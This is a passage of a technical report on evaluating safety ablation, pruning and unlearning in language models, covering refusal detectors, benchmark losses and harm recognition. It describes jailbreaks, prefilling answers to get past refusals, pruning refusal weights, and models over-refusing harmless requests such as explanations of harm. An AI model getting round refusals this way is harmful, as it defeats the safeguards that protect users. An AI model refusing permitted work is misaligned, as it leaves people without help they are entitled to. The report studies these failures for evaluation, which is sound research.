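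A keyword detector would count many of these apologies as refusals. Cui and colleagues used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" to detect refusals in their largest set. In samples from two intact models, its results differed from a GPT-4 judge's by only 2.4% and 1.2%. But on pruned Qwen2.5-14B, a detector of this kind could count around 73% of responses to harmless financial questions as refusals, when 1.4% were.

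Testing one harmless subject is not enough to measure over-refusal. The same pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, so its low refusal rate in finance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a content moderator or a safety researcher. The harmless prompts need to cover the subjects closest to what the ablation targeted, with separate results for each.

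A developer could reduce refusals of harmless requests by adding legitimate questions about finance, medicine and security to the harmless examples used to decide which weights to protect from pruning. The developer could then measure refusals on different questions from the same subjects.

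## Measuring what else the model loses

An ablated model may still answer harmless requests, but less well than before. This matters to ordinary users and affects how to interpret the safety results, because a model that can no longer write working instructions for a harmless task, such as baking bread, is unlikely to write them for building a bomb.

### How a broken model passes a jailbreak test

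When Mehrbod and colleagues let their ablated Llama-2 model write whole answers, it answered one jailbreak with "I cannot assist you are you are you are" and another by repeating "Sure". A keyword judge would count the first answer as a refusal and the second as a successful attack. Neither would help an attacker, but only because the model had stopped writing sentences. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test ordinary prompts, so it is unclear whether the model failed on everything or only on prompts that end in a gibberish suffix. Testing harmless requests with and without such a suffix would show which.

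Milder damage is harder to notice. Suppose a 20-step set of instructions works only if every step is right. If the intact model gets each step right 98% of the time, its instructions work about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If an ablation lowers the rate per step to 90%, they work about 12% of the time, whether they are harmful or harmless, but a test with one-step questions would show a loss of only 8 points. To rule out general damage as the explanation for a drop in harmful output, the harmless tests must require answers as long and intricate as the harmful ones.

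### Benchmark losses

Park and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, at each stage of ASGUARD:

| Model | Intact | Heads set to zero | Learned scaling only | ASGUARD, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% | 74.0% | 73.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.2% | 71.5% | 50.3% | 72.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.5% | 60.1% | 59.5% | 60.6% |

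Zeroing the heads did little damage except in Llama, which lost 3 points on MMLU. The benchmark has about 14,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain a loss of that size.

Scaling did far more damage to Gemma, whose MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 50.3%. Guessing alone scores 25%, so the model lost 46% of its accuracy above chance. Past-tense attacks succeeded about a third less often on the scaled model, but its raw MMLU score had also fallen by nearly a third. The model also refused slightly fewer plainly toxic prompts than before, even though the scaling was trained to produce refusals. These results look more like general damage than a targeted repair. An ordinary fine-tuning defence on the same model stopped every past-tense attack but lowered its MMLU score even more, to 43.1%.

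The complete method restored Gemma's score because it removes the scaling after fine-tuning. Developers should therefore run the benchmarks on the exact version they plan to release.

MMLU can miss much of what a model loses, since the usual scoring only checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. Orgad and colleagues used a wider set of tests, covering quiz questions, reasoning, science, mathematics, computer code and instruction following. They also had another model rate the helpfulness of answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions. Most scores changed little after pruning with B-TAP, and instruction following dropped the most.

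They found that the pruned models had become more cautious, which may explain part of that drop. Compliance and quality can be measured separately here, as they were earlier for harmful answers. If a score on harmless tasks falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the model may be refusing a tenth of the tasks or doing all of them a tenth worse. Reporting the refusal rate and the average quality of the remaining answers distinguishes the two. A real loss of quality in following instructions would complicate a safety claim, since harmful requests are also instructions and the same loss could make the answers to them worse.

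A wide set of tests is useful because pruning can damage unexpected abilities. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues pruned models so that fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject would not cause misbehaviour on others. One version of Qwen2.5-14B, pruned of weights chosen using reckless advice about extreme sports, became significantly worse at writing code, even though they had limited the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions to a tenth when choosing how much to prune.

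A test with few questions can also miss a real loss. HumanEval, one of their coding tests, has only 164 problems. At an accuracy near 60%, each score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so comparing the two models' overall scores could easily miss a 5-point loss. Comparing the intact and ablated models problem by problem gives a more precise estimate of the loss.

### Coherence and nearby tasks

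Orgad and colleagues checked whether pruned models still wrote sensibly by having a larger model rate the coherence of their text from 0 to 1. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on ordinary text and rises as the model gets worse at predicting it. The table shows both measures before and after pruning aimed at harmful answers. For the last two rows, they supplied the opening words of each answer to get past refusals.

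| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average accuracy on reasoning tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Coherence, quiz answers | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Coherence, explanations of harm | 0.82 → 0.82 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| Coherence, answers to harmful requests | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |

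The losses in the first three rows are small but not negligible. If the average in the second row covers the six reasoning tests that Orgad and colleagues list, random guessing would score about 37.5%. In that case, the pruned models lost about 20% (Llama) and 14% (Qwen) of their accuracy above chance. The TriviaQA results are also biased toward showing a small loss, because Orgad and colleagues used TriviaQA to choose the pruning strength.

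Qwen's coherence fell much more on harmful requests than on quiz questions or explanations of harm. General damage should have affected the explanations about as much as the harmful requests, since both call for open-ended text on the same subjects. In Llama, coherence on harmful requests barely changed while the harmfulness score fell from 0.55 to 0.04, so incoherence can't be the main reason for that drop. More likely, the model went back to refusing after the supplied opening. Once refusals were also disabled, the pruned models often produced incoherent or degenerate text.

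A model can also break down on one subject while appearing to work normally on others. After Orgad and colleagues pruned Llama's weights for explaining harm, the model kept 67% accuracy on TriviaQA, and its quiz answers scored 0.92 for coherence. It refused only 23% of harmful requests, but on those requests coherence fell to 0.23 and harmfulness to 0.03. The model could no longer explain harm either, scoring 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The harmfulness score and quiz results alone would miss this damage and could make the pruning look like a clean removal of harmful capability, so evaluations also need to test nearby legitimate tasks.

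### The factual-knowledge control

In Orgad and colleagues' factual-recall control, harmful output fell roughly in proportion to quiz accuracy, so B-TAP does not remove every ability without affecting others. They conclude that factual recall may depend on basic language circuits that many other behaviours share. They don't claim that harmful answers are the only behaviour B-TAP can separate.

The control also provides a yardstick for general damage:

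selectivity = (share of harmfulness lost) / (share of factual accuracy lost)

The ratio is about 1 when damage is proportional. The table shows the ratio for Orgad and colleagues' results with refusals disabled and the loss of TriviaQA accuracy from pruning capped at 5 percentage points. The ratios are minimums because the actual loss may have been smaller than the cap.

| Model | Harmfulness lost | Largest share of accuracy lost | Selectivity, at least |
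|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2% | 7.4% | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.3% | 7.2% | 11.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B after DPO | 83.1% | 11.4% | 7.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B after SFT | 38.5% | 11.6% | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.2% | 7.5% | 1.6 |

General damage of the kind seen in the control explains very little of the drop for Llama and Qwen, but it could explain most of the drop for Mistral. Results on new requests from HEx-PHI support this reading. Llama lost only 48% of its harmfulness on those requests, which is still about eight times its proportional loss on TriviaQA.

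This measure is rough, partly because the control used only prefilling. Orgad and colleagues also scored the weights on each model's own quiz answers and don't mention discarding the wrong ones. About a third of the models' quiz answers were wrong, so the pruning may have targeted the ability to answer quiz questions as much as the facts.

### Harms that depend on facts

The control suggests that removing factual weights might reduce harmful output either because harmful answers need the facts or because the pruning damages language in general. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by comparing requests that need specialised knowledge, such as how to make a poison, with requests that need little, such as insults. If the loss of facts is the cause, the poison answers should get worse sooner than the insults.

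Either explanation is a problem for a developer who wants to ablate dangerous knowledge. B-TAP preserves general ability by leaving most factual knowledge in place and disrupting the model's ability to produce harmful answers. This may be enough for hate speech, where the answer itself does the harm. With a poison or a pathogen, much of the harm comes from the facts, and a user might still collect them through a series of innocent-looking questions. None of the five HEx-PHI categories in the main tests was specifically about chemical or biological weapons, so the published results provide little evidence of how B-TAP would perform there.

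Unlearning, which targets the hazardous facts themselves, can also lower accuracy on related harmless questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applied RMU, the method that scrambles activations, to hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Accuracy also fell by 51% on harmless questions closely related to the hazardous ones, but by only about 1% on MMLU and 3% on its school and college biology questions, which were too broad to reveal most of the damage.

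*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such losses to changes in internal representations that harmful and harmless subjects share. Standard unlearning methods work better on isolated knowledge, such as the biographies of invented authors, so success there is poor evidence that a method will preserve knowledge of legitimate virology.

*RippleBench* (2025) measures how far the damage from unlearning spreads. It starts with 584 topics from WMDP's hazardous biology questions and adds progressively less related ones, for about 350,000 questions in total. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became more distant, but after TAR or GradDiff it stayed low at every distance. A loss that doesn't fade with distance indicates a generally weaker model rather than damage confined to neighbouring knowledge. The same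 test would work for an ablation, with the intact model's accuracy at each distance as the baseline.

### Model size

How much general ability a model loses to ablation also depends on its size. Orgad and colleagues found that B-TAP could not separate harmful answers from general ability in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and separated them most cleanly at 14 and 32 billion parameters. Park and colleagues describe small models such as Phi-3-mini as too sensitive for interventions on attention heads. A failed ablation in a very small model is therefore weak evidence that the method would fail in a larger one.

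The trend doesn't mean ablation keeps getting safer with size. The pruned 32-billion-parameter model kept more harmful capability on new requests than the 14-billion-parameter one, and it lost more of its protection after fine-tuning on Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions. After that training, harmfulness was 59% lower in the pruned 14-billion-parameter model than in its unpruned counterpart, while the same comparison for the 32-billion-parameter model showed a 32% reduction. Orgad and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from differences between models, because they chose the settings to show that separation was possible and other settings might work better. They also suggest that harmful capabilities overlap more as models grow, so a targeted change may be more likely to affect all of them.

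### Damage to recognising and refusing harm

Some of the abilities at risk are ones that make a model safe. A model used for content moderation, for example, has to recognise harmful text and explain what is wrong with it. Pruning for harmful answers left these abilities largely in place, but pruning refusals damaged them. Orgad and colleagues removed refusals with an earlier method and with a variant of their own that deletes far fewer weights:

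| Measure | Intact | Refusals pruned, earlier method | Refusals pruned, their variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmless requests judged harmless | 98% | 37% | 61% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | | | |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Harmful requests judged harmful | 99% | 18% | 63% |
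| Harmless requests judged harmless | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Llama began to see harm in harmless requests, while Qwen began to miss real harm. A test that used only harmful requests would have found nothing wrong with Llama. The explanations failed in different ways too. With the variant, the models tended to carry out a harmful request when asked to explain its dangers. With the earlier method, Qwen wrote fluent explanations with the wrong reasons, as in the "pirate software" example. (The intact models had the opening words of their answers supplied and the pruned ones did not, so the comparison is not exact.)

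These results also limit what the refusal-disabled test can measure. Pruning refusals is a useful way to find out what harmful content a model can write, but the pruned model doesn't reliably show how well the original recognises harm. Evaluators should test recognition on a version with its refusal weights intact, and supply the opening of its answer if it refuses.

Orgad and colleagues also tried to prune the ability to detect harm. In Llama, they found no setting that removed it without also reducing quiz accuracy and coherence, and all three collapsed at higher pruning strengths. In Qwen2.5-14B, the pruned model answered "no" whenever asked whether a request was harmful. Its average on the reasoning tests fell from 66% to 51%, although the researchers describe its other abilities as largely intact. Some of those tests use yes-or-no questions, so the model may have lost part of its ability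 to answer "yes" to any question.

Yin, Han and Li (2026) found in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that disabling a few safety-relevant attention heads can be enough to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. An ablation meant as a defence could disable such heads by accident, especially if the developer chose its targets with only one kind of jailbreak in mind. The developer should therefore give the intact and ablated models the same harmful requests without any jailbreak, and check that the ablated model refuses at least as often.
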